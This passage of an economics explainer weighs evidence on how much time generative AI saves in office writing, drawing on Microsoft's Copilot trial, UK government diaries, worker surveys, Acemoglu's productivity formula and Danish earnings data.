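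| Design | People per group to detect a 20% saving |
|---|---|
| One longer text, with Noy and Zhang's spread | about 80 |
| One short email, with Trane's spread | about 575 |
| One short email after a baseline email | about 430 |
| Four short emails after a baseline email | about 215 |

The last two rows assume a correlation of 0.5 between a person's times on any two emails, which a small pilot could check. The table also assumes that the researchers average each person's four times. Counting those times as if they came from four different people would be a mistake, because a slow writer is likely to be slow on all four emails. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this inflating the units of analysis.

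By this estimate, Trane would have needed about 18 times as many people to detect a 20% saving on its single email. If a trial of that size measured no saving, the 95% interval would run from about a 14% saving to a 17% slowdown, so the researchers could rule out a 20% saving on that email.

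## Do the savings appear in real jobs?

In the largest randomised trial of AI in ordinary office work, people with access to Microsoft's Copilot spent 1.4 fewer hours per week (12%) on email than people without it. They didn't spend measurably less time on documents or meetings, and they answered about as many emails as before. Workers who estimate their own time savings often report large ones, even for writing emails, where timed tasks show little gain. It is unclear what workers do with the time they save.

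### The Copilot field trial

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* describes the trial, which Microsoft ran with 66 large firms and 7,137 workers between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm could buy at most 300 Copilot licences at the time, and agreed to allocate at least 50 of them at random among workers who had joined the study. The other participants worked without Copilot for six months. Participants were not given set tasks, and those with Copilot did not have to use it.

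Telemetry recorded when people read emails, attended meetings and edited documents, during the trial and for several months before it. The researchers compared how much each group's habits changed, much as Noy and Zhang compared people's first and second tasks. The records contain no text, so they can't show whether the work got better or worse.

About 91% of workers with a Copilot licence tried it at least once, but the median worker used it in only 39% of the weeks. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted use better than the worker's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents did, perhaps because some firms offered more training.

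AI use was still patchy in 2026. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers four times between August 2025 and May 2026 about the main tasks in their jobs. For about three in five tasks, at most 20% of the people who did the task used AI for it, and the share didn't exceed 70% for any task. If AI saves 40% of the time on a task but only half the workers use it, the average time falls by 20%.

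Microsoft makes Copilot, and three of the trial's four researchers worked there. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms, which were keen to try the tool early and may have gained more from it than others would. But workers in the control group could use ChatGPT, and a few obtained Copilot licences, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

### How much less time on email?

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reported first results from 56 of the firms. The researchers published the full paper in May 2025 and revised it in November.

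| Version | What it measures | Effect of access, per week | Effect of use, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, first report | Time reading emails | 12 minutes less (7%) | 31 minutes less (18%) |
| May 2025, full paper | Time in Outlook | 1.3 hours less (11%) | 3.6 hours less (31%) |
| November 2025, revision | Time in Outlook | 1.4 hours less (12%) | 2 hours less (17%) |

The effect of access barely changed between the May results and the November revision, but the effect of use fell by almost half, probably because the revision also counts many lighter users. As in Contractor and Reyes's study, the effect of use is the effect of access divided by the rise in usage. In May the researchers counted only people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, and the results imply that access raised their share by about 36 percentage points. The November results imply a rise of about 70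 points.

The 3.6-hour figure is probably too high, because the division assumes that only people who meet the definition of a user save any time. If lighter users also saved some, the calculation adds their savings to the figure for regular users. The 1.4-hour figure doesn't have this problem.

The much larger gap, between 12 minutes and 1.4 hours, comes from the definition of time on email. Time in Outlook consists of sessions, each of which starts when someone opens an email and continues until 15 minutes pass without another one. Someone who opens an email at 9:00, 9:10, 9:20 and 9:30 and reads each for a minute has spent 4 minutes reading, but the session lasts at least half an hour. If the same person reads all four one after another at 9:00, the session can be far shorter, even though the reading takes just as long.

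Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week in Outlook by this measure. In the first report, the control group spent 2.8 hours a week reading emails. Most of the session time must therefore have gone to writing, other Outlook activity, or unrelated work between emails.

Part of the 1.4 hours could therefore come from people handling email in fewer, longer batches. The May paper supports this, since workers with access had 1.4 more hours a week of "concentration time", meaning blocks of at least 30 minutes without Outlook activity during the working day. Fewer interruptions may be valuable, but the email itself may not have taken 1.4 hours less work.

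### Less time on email without faster writing

A saving of 1.4 hours a week on email is compatible with Trane's saving of 7 seconds on writing one. The workers in the first Copilot report read about 164 emails a week but replied in only 13.5 conversations. With one reply per conversation, Trane's 7 seconds would add up to about a minute and a half a week.

Faster writing can hardly explain the whole drop in Outlook time. If each reply took 211 seconds, the median for the Trane email without AI, 13.5 replies a week would take about 47 minutes. Even a tool that wrote them all instantly would save only those 47 minutes, well short of the 1.4-hour drop. Workers may have written more emails than this, by replying several times in some conversations or starting new ones, but they could save much more time on reading, sorting and switching between emails.

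Dillon and colleagues found that workers with access opened 9 fewer emails a week (about 6%) and spent a few seconds less on each one they opened. They replied in about 13.3 conversations a week, versus 13.5 in the control group. They also replied 18 minutes sooner after first opening a message. But the average delay was almost eight hours, so it mostly reflects when people got round to replying.

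Managers seem to have saved reading time mainly by opening about 10 fewer emails a week, and other staff mainly by spending less time on each email. These results come from the smaller set of firms that shared job titles, and neither group's total reading time fell by a statistically significant amount.

### Documents and meetings

The first report also found that access to Copilot shortened the time to complete a Word document by about half a day, or 6%. Regular users finished almost a day sooner. The average document took 7.5 days, counted from the first edit until the author and any colleagues had made 90% of all edits. That includes nights, weekends and days spent waiting for comments, so the 6% isn't comparable to Noy and Zhang's 40% saving in working time.

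The average also depends on which documents people write. Someone who takes 10 days over a report and then adds a two-day memo averages 6 days per document, although the report took as long as ever. Dillon and colleagues say the shorter average came mainly from an increase in quickly finished documents, with no fall in the number that took more than a week.

In the full paper in May, the estimated gain had shrunk from half a day to about 5 hours of calendar time out of 187, and that saving could easily be due to chance. This analysis covered only people who regularly used Word before the trial, and it allowed for similarities among workers at the same firm, which widened the margin of error. Copilot access did shorten completion time by 14% for documents with more than one author, perhaps because it helped people keep up with their colleagues' edits. The November revision still found no significant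 average change in time spent on documents.

Regular users of Copilot didn't spend clearly less time working in Word either. The May results imply a 95% interval from about 10 minutes less per week to 39 minutes more. Workers averaged 1.6 hours a week in Word before the trial, so a 40% saving on the same amount of writing would have cut that by about 39 minutes. Either the saving on real documents was much smaller, or people used the time to write and revise more. Copilot's drafting function in Word was also the least used of the three functions the researchers studied, so many documents probably involved little AI.

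Workers with access to Copilot didn't spend less time in meetings, although they used it more in Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, than in Outlook or Word. They were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* suggests that people can change how they handle their own inbox, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The trial only weakly supports this explanation. Workers with more Copilot users among their close colleagues didn't change their meeting habits more than others did, but even they had few close colleagues who used it.

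### What workers say they save

UK government trials of Copilot relied mostly on workers' own reports. In a cross-government trial, civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The figure at the Department for Work and Pensions was 19 minutes a day, with 25 minutes for writing emails. The 19 minutes probably isn't a total across all tasks, since the email figure alone is larger.

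Timed tasks don't support a saving of 25 minutes a day on writing emails unless people write unusually long ones. At Trane's saving of 7 seconds per email, a person would have to write about 214 emails a day to save that much. Using AI for one delicate message like those in Noy and Zhang's trial could save perhaps 10 minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade collected the most detailed reports. During one week in November 2024, it asked licence holders to keep a diary of every task they did with Copilot, noting how long each took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. About a third returned a usable diary, 300 in all.

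The department then counted the time spent on a task as a loss instead of a saving if the person didn't use what Copilot produced or did the task only because they had Copilot.

| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Adjusted for unused output | Adjusted for unused output and extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a document | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Summarising a meeting | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
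| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing a document | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Preparing a presentation | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

Drafting documents kept most of its saving because staff used most of the drafts and would have written the documents anyway. Data analysis lost more than two thirds of its saving, mainly because people did analyses they would not otherwise have done. It makes sense not to count a saving on this extra work, but treating all the time spent on it as a loss ignores any value it had.

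Multiplying each task's average saving in the diary by the number of times people did it gives a rough total of nearly an hour a day per person before the adjustments and about 25 minutes after them. Extra tasks account for most of the difference. The adjusted figure is very close to the cross-government trial's 26 minutes, but it could be too high because people who used Copilot little may have been less likely to return a diary.

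Emails contributed about 5% of the adjusted total, while meeting summaries and document drafts made up about half. The 300 people recorded 167 emails in the week. If they replied to as many conversations as the workers in Microsoft's trial, they used Copilot for about 4% of them. They probably chose the longer or harder ones, so the average saving of 12 minutes is unlikely to be typical of their emails.

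### Why self-reports mislead

In Microsoft's common-task study, participants thought Copilot had saved them 36 minutes, but the measured saving was 12. To estimate the saving, they had to compare the time they had just spent with a guess at how long the task would have taken without the tool. Noy and Zhang's participants had only to report how long each task took, which is easier, and their reports matched the records well. People can apparently report the length of a task they have just finished much more accurately than they can guess the length of one they didn't do.

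People can also mistake less effort for less time. The clinicians at Stanford rated their workload lower once they had AI drafts, although their replies took just as long. People asked to estimate how much time they saved may be reporting this relief. They may also forget time spent on failed prompts, or remember only the tasks that went well.

People can be wrong about the direction of a saving as well as its size, so dividing every self-reported saving by three wouldn't correct the error. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. The Department for Business and Trade found a similar conflict on data analysis, where its diaries showed a saving but the few people it observed took longer with Copilot. On presentations, the diaries showed no adjusted saving, but people worked faster with Copilot in the observed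 task.

People's estimates of the time they save over a whole working day vary less than the results for separate tasks. In a Microsoft survey, early users of Copilot reported saving 14 minutes a day on average. In the Korean survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, AI users reported that it cut their working time by 3.8%, or about 18 minutes of an eight-hour day.

| Evidence | Method | Minutes saved per working day |
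|---|---|---|
| Microsoft survey of early users | Workers' estimates | 14 |
| *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, AI users | Workers' estimates | 18 |
| Department for Business and Trade diary | Workers' estimates, adjusted | about 25 |
| Copilot field trial, time in Outlook | Telemetry, effect of access | 17 |
| Copilot field trial, reading emails | Telemetry, effect of access | about 2 |

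The surveys and the Outlook figure measure different things, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The surveys cover all of a person's work with AI, while the Outlook figure covers only email and includes gaps between messages. If time spent reading is the better measure, the telemetry confirms only a small part of the savings workers report. Researchers could compare the two directly by asking participants in a randomised trial to estimate their own savings, then checking the answers against their telemetry.

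All these figures are for tools available in 2025 or earlier. Newer models could save more time, but they could also lead people to take on more tasks, as some of the department's staff did.

### Where the time goes

The Copilot trial found little sign that workers used the saved time to produce more. The November revision reports that people with access replied to about as many emails, attended about as many meetings and finished about as many documents as before. They may have done more work that these measures don't capture, such as thinking through a problem or calling a customer.

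In the Microsoft survey, 22% of users said they saved more than half an hour a day. When asked how they spent it, 53% of this group chose focus work. This fits the extra concentration time in the trial, but an hour without email could also be a break. Respondents may also prefer to say they spent the time working, because their employer pays for the tool.

Some of the saved time goes to rest. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* is based on a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who used AI estimated how much time it saved them on each task and how much they now produced, with their earlier output set at 100. The two answers had a correlation of 0.008, so people who reported saving more time didn't tend to report larger increases in output. The researchers conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure at work, such as longer breaks.

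That conclusion goes further than the data, because a correlation near zero doesn't show that output stayed the same. If everyone had produced 10% more, regardless of how much time they saved, the correlation would also be zero. Both answers were also guesses, and random errors in guesses can hide a real connection between them. Leisure, which the survey measured directly, rose by 1.3 percentage points of work time, only about a third of the 3.8% saving. The rest may have gone to other tasks, or people may have overestimated the saving.

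The survey gives other reasons to think people value the free time. Workers who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs, even after the researchers accounted for changes in output. But the savings were very uneven. About half of the AI users reported little or no change in their working time, and 70% of a typical user's saving came from a single task. Over a third of users said their output had fallen, and 40% of them said they weren't yet used to the tools.

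In the Copilot trial, some of the remaining savings came outside working hours. According to the November revision, people with access spent a quarter of an hour less per week in Microsoft's programs outside their normal schedule, including evenings, a fall of 9%. This is one of the few results about where the time went that were measured rather than recalled from memory.

Time saved on writing can also go into checking, but the Department for Business and Trade diaries suggest that this varies by task. For 51% of the emails, staff said they spent less time on quality assurance with Copilot. They reported spending more time on it in 30% of the entries for presentations and 29% of those for reviewing code. Less time on checking could mean that people found fewer mistakes to correct or that they looked less carefully.

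None of these studies compared the quality of people's everyday work, so the hardest question to answer is whether the time saved leads to better work. Dillon and colleagues found that workers with Copilot read 6% more of their coworkers' Word documents while the coworkers were still editing them. The researchers interpret this as a sign that workers gave more feedback, which could improve the documents. In interviews at the Department for Business and Trade, some staff said they now spent more time on policy and strategy, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

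The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement in the work of those who had it. But measuring productivity wasn't a main aim of the evaluation, which collected little data on it, and a gain of 25 minutes a day would be hard for a colleague to notice. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* cites research from Denmark, where chatbots are also common at work, that found no measurable effect on workers' hours or earnings.

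## What do task savings imply for labour productivity?

Even a large time saving on one kind of text may barely change labour productivity, because people write for only part of the day and use AI for only some of that writing. If a job is one-fifth writing, the Trane savings would free between 3% and 7% of its hours, depending on how much of the writing is email. For the US economy, estimates of the productivity gain range from about 1% in total over ten years to almost 2% every year.

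### From four tasks to a job

The time saved across a whole job is the average of the percentage savings on its tasks, weighted by the share of working time each task took before AI. Going by the Trane medians, a worker who does each of the four tasks once needs 733 seconds without the assistant and 459 with it, a saving of 37%. Most people write far more emails than summaries, so the table compares doing each task once with a mix in which email takes up 70% of writing time.

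| Task | Time saving | Share of time, one of each | Adds to total | Share of time, mostly email | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 3.3% | 29% | 1.0 points | 70% | 2.3 points |
| Summary | 69.0% | 34% | 23.3 points | 10% | 6.9 points |
| Instructions | 45.9% | 18% | 8.3 points | 10% | 4.6 points |
| Outline | 24.8% | 19% | 4.8 points | 10% | 2.5 points |
| **All writing** | | 100% | **37%** | 100% | **16%** |

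If writing takes up a fifth of a 40-hour week, cutting writing time by 37% frees about 3 hours, or 7% of the week. A 16% cut frees about 80 minutes, or 3%. Even a tool that wrote everything instantly could raise output per hour by at most 25%, because the other four-fifths of the work would take as long as before.

These figures assume that the worker uses AI for every text, that the texts are as good as before and don't take colleagues longer to read, and that the freed time goes into equally productive work. If the worker used AI for only half of the writing, the 7% gain would fall to just under 4%. If a third of the freed time also went to longer breaks, it would be about 2.5%.

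AI use is especially low in some jobs that involve a lot of routine text. Bick and colleagues compared actual use with the use they expected from ratings of what AI can do. Only 8% of receptionists used AI at work, compared with an expected 54%, and 17% of medical secretaries did, compared with an expected 61%. The researchers suggest that fixed procedures and rules on confidential data may limit use in these jobs. Use may still spread within jobs as people gain experience. Workers performed an average of 4.7 tasks, and those who had started using AI at least six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs.

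### Acemoglu's estimate for the economy

Economists can apply the same arithmetic to a whole country. According to a result called Hulten's theorem, the productivity gain roughly equals the share of GDP that comes from the affected tasks, multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, uses this to estimate the effect of AI on the United States over ten years:

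1. AI could do more than half of the work in tasks that make up 20% of the economy.
2. Using AI would be profitable for 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy (0.20 × 0.23).
3. On these tasks, AI saves 27% of labour costs. This is the average of Noy and Zhang's 40% and a 14% gain among customer service staff.
4. Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, so the total cost saving is 14.4% (0.27 × 0.535).
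5. The productivity gain is 0.66% over the whole decade (0.046 × 0.144).

The 0.66% is a gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If businesses also invest more, in proportion to that gain, GDP rises by 1.16%, which is closer to a gain in labour productivity.

Acemoglu considers even these numbers too high, because the trials tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He assumes a saving of only 7% on harder tasks, which make up about a quarter of the affected work. This lowers the two results to 0.53% and 0.93%. Writing and drafting generally count as easy under his method, so most writing tasks keep the full 27% saving.

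Acemoglu's 27% average combines time savings with the customer service study's 14% increase in problems solved per hour. That increase is equivalent to a time saving of about 12%, which would lower the average only to 26%. Acemoglu also leaves out changes in quality, although Noy and Zhang found that grades improved.

The next table shows what his formula gives with other inputs. Only the first row is his own result.

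| Inputs | Total factor productivity | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.66% | 1.2% |
| Time saving of 16%, as in the mostly-email mix | 0.40% | 0.7% |
| Time saving of 69%, as on the Trane summary | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| AI is profitable for all the tasks in step 1 | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| The same, with Noy and Zhang's time saving of 40% | 4.3% | 7.5% |

The estimated productivity gain depends more on how much work AI affects than on which writing trial's time saving is used. Even if AI cut the time spent on every affected task by 69%, GDP would rise by only 3% over ten years.

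### The disputed inputs

The 23% in step 2 is the least reliable number when applied to office writing. It comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated how often automating tasks such as visual checks would save a business money. A business may have to build a vision system for one purpose, while an employee can use an existing chatbot. Acemoglu acknowledges that the share could differ for other kinds of AI, but says he has no other source for it.

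The 20% in step 1 is also dated because it relies on GPT-4's ratings of task descriptions. Bick and colleagues cite later research in which newer models gave notably different ratings.

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticises Acemoglu for leaving gains from better science out of his calculation. He excluded them because he thought large scientific advances were unlikely within ten years. The post argues that an estimate is misleading if many of the gains arrive in years 10 to 15.

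Acemoglu also gives reasons why the gain could be smaller than he calculates. Small firms may adopt AI slowly, and reorganising work around a new technology is expensive. He cites research which predicted that the full benefits of digital technologies would take at least 20 years to appear.

Acemoglu cites a much higher forecast from the bank Goldman Sachs, which expects AI to raise global GDP by 7%. His formula gives a similar figure for the United States if AI is profitable for every task in step 1 and cuts the time each one takes by 40%, though Goldman Sachs may have reached its number differently.

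### Asking workers how many hours they save

Economists can ask workers how much time AI already saves them, rather than predict how much work it will affect. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), published by the St. Louis Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, reports a national survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They asked people who had used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it.

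In November 2024, workers who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their working hours. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use it, the saving was 1.4%. In a standard model of the economy, this implies a productivity gain of 1.1%.

The reported saving has grown since then. FRED's data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* puts it at 2.17% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026. If the conversion still holds, that is a productivity gain of about 1.7%. Among business and finance staff, the saving more than doubled, from 1.5% of hours in early 2025 to 3.2% in early 2026, according to FRED. In South Korea, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* found a saving of 1.4% across all workers in mid-2025.

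If American workers' estimates are right, the productivity gain has already passed what Acemoglu expected for the whole decade. Their estimates of the saving per task are close to his. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that workers used AI in 6.3% of their hours in the second quarter of 2026. Work that took 6.3 hours with AI would have taken 6.3 + 2.2 = 8.5 hours without it, a saving of about 26%, compared with Acemoglu's 27%.

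The larger difference is the amount of work involved, since 6.3% of hours is already more than the 4.6% of the economy in Acemoglu's calculation, though the two shares aren't strictly comparable. The share of hours worked with AI is also uncertain. For late 2024, the economists could only place it between 1.3% and 5.4%.

In principle, the survey question accounts for checking time. Someone who saved three hours on drafting but spent one hour correcting the drafts should answer two. But people may forget the corrections, and they probably don't know how long their colleagues spent on the same text. The answer options also range from less than one additional hour to more than four, so nobody can report that AI slowed them down. The Korean survey allowed that answer, and workers reported taking longer on average for 10 of the 156 tasks.

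Each person in the American survey gives one answer for the whole week, so savings on email can't be separated from savings on summaries. The survey also can't show how accurate those answers are. If respondents overestimated their savings as much as participants in Microsoft's common-task study did, the true figure would be 0.7% of hours instead of 2.17%, but the error may well differ between a single task and a week's work.

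### Estimates from conversation logs

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* uses records of what people ask a chatbot to do. Claude estimated how much time AI saved on each task. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*, Claude also estimated the share of time workers spend on each part of their job, and occupations with a larger share of total pay counted for more. The result was an estimated gain in US labour productivity of 1.8% a year for ten years, or about 20% in total.

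This is far above Acemoglu's figure, partly because the time savings are larger (56% for hardware problems, for example). Anthropic also assumes that everyone uses AI for all suitable tasks, as Bick and colleagues point out. They explain that logs can't supply the missing number, because people who don't use AI leave no conversations. To estimate the gain for the economy, researchers also need to know how much work people do with AI:

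productivity gain = share of all work done with AI × average gain on that work

The logs don't include time people spend outside the conversation, such as when they compare a summary with its source or edit a draft in Word. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates may therefore be too high. The omission matters most for the tasks with the largest apparent savings. Reading the whole article would have cut the saving on the Trane summary from 69% to about 36%.

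The first estimate didn't account for failed tasks either. Anthropic later estimated that, when other software sent the requests, Claude succeeded on about 60% of tasks under an hour long and about 45% of those over five hours. The Decoder reports that accounting for failures cut the productivity estimate roughly in half. On the other hand, the original 1.8% excludes model improvements and more advanced uses of existing models.

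Logs are better than a weekly survey at showing differences between tasks, but they rarely show the user's job. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of the conversations in OpenAI's data were labelled "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations whose official task list includes editing. Most others edit as part of another task, such as preparing a report or a legal document, so the logs may assign their time savings to the wrong kind of work. The correlation between the task shares in Anthropic's logs and those in the researchers' own survey was only 0.34.

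### Pay and hours in Denmark

If AI makes people much more productive, their pay or hours might eventually change. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such changes in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect, including office clerks, journalists and marketing staff. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours.

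Chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than similar non-users, but the gap existed before ChatGPT came out. In the two years after its release, neither earnings nor hours changed noticeably more for users than for non-users. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect of more than 2%. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day.

The time savings in the writing trials are compatible with finding no detectable change in earnings or hours. In an earlier version of their study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3%. If a third of the gain in output reached workers' pay, earnings would rise by about 1%, too little for the study to distinguish from zero. Official hours may not change either, since an employee who finishes a summary three minutes sooner usually stays at work until the same time.

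More surprisingly, earnings didn't change for people who said they saved over an hour a day, or more than an eighth of an eight-hour day. Either they overestimated the saving or their employers didn't reward them for it.

In the Danish survey, 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% mentioned more breaks or leisure. The Korean researchers concluded that most of the gain went to leisure, but the two surveys asked different questions.

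Comparing users with non-users would also miss any effect of AI that raised or lowered everyone's pay by the same amount. Humlum and Vestergaard tested for such wider effects in several ways and found no sign of them, but their data end in December 2024.

### Employment and productivity in the United States

Humlum and Vestergaard cite research that found a sharp fall since 2022 in the employment of young workers in American occupations that AI could affect. They found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, so AI may not be the cause. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, most firms in the bank's region expected AI to change their staffing little or not at all over the next year, and reported that it helped them produce more with the staff they had.

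US labour productivity grew by 2.16% a year from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to mid-2025, compared with 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019, according to *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025). The difference adds up to about 1.8 percentage points over two and a half years. The paper estimates that AI may have contributed up to 1.3%, but this is based on workers' own estimates of the time they saved, not on the productivity data.

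The faster growth could also have other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found the improvement "not yet broad-based", with a few industries responsible for most of it. If faster office writing were an important cause, gains would probably appear in many industries, since nearly all employ people who write emails and reports. But the gains could also be concentrated because some industries have adopted AI faster than others. Fortune adds that new technologies usually take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms.

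National productivity figures can't show whether AI saves 3% or 30% of the time spent on email. Suppose writing email takes up 3% of all working hours and people use AI for half of it. The difference between the two savings is about 0.4% of working hours. Spread over three years, that is a little over 0.1% a year, far too small to pick out among everything else that affects productivity.

Firms don't sell most office texts, so when an employee writes an internal summary in 77 seconds instead of 248, measured productivity rises only if the firm then sells more or better goods and services, or needs fewer hours for the same sales. Measured productivity wouldn't confirm or refute the Trane results, since it could rise because of programming or something unrelated to AI, and it could stay flat because people may use the saved time for work that adds little to sales.

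### New tasks and a changed demand for text

Acemoglu points out that writing trials can't show whether a firm would need fewer people for the task, because everyone in them produces the same text. The trials also can't show whether the firm would order more texts, different ones or none at all.

People can produce more text when it takes less time to write. If someone responds to the Trane saving by making three summaries instead of one, they take 231 seconds, nearly as long as the 248 seconds for a single summary by hand. This makes the worker more productive only if the two extra summaries are useful to someone. Acemoglu warns that some new uses of AI, such as misleading advertisements, could add to GDP while making people worse off.

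Customers may also stop paying others to write. On online marketplaces for freelance work, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. A trial that times freelancers' work would not measure this fall in demand.

AI also creates new work. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, about 8% of chatbot users whose employer did nothing to promote AI had taken on new kinds of tasks because of it, compared with about 17% of those whose employer did promote it. Around 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported additional work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

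Faster writing may not speed up the whole process. If a contract needs a lawyer's approval and the lawyer is busy until Friday, drafting it on Monday instead of Tuesday doesn't get it to the client any sooner. Anthropic likewise expects that tasks AI speeds up only a little could become bottlenecks. A firm might gain more by changing who has to approve what, but a trial with one person and one text can't measure that gain.

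### Systems that write without a person pasting

Newer systems can find the source, write the text and deliver it on their own, so workers don't have to copy and paste as they did in the Trane trial. The time a worker spends on the task then depends mainly on how much checking the text needs and how often it is unusable.

Suppose such a system writes the Trane summary and a person checks every result. Reading the article takes 81 seconds and reading the summary another 17. If 60% of the summaries are usable and the person rewrites the rest at 167 seconds each, the average time per summary is 165 seconds, 34% less than the control group's 248 seconds. If 95% are usable, the saving is 57%. Higher reliability can't raise the saving above 60% as long as someone reads the article and the summary every time.

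The saving would be much larger if people checked only a sample. If they checked one summary in ten and 95% were usable, each summary would take about 11 seconds on average, a saving of 96%. However, most of the unusable summaries would reach their readers uncorrected.
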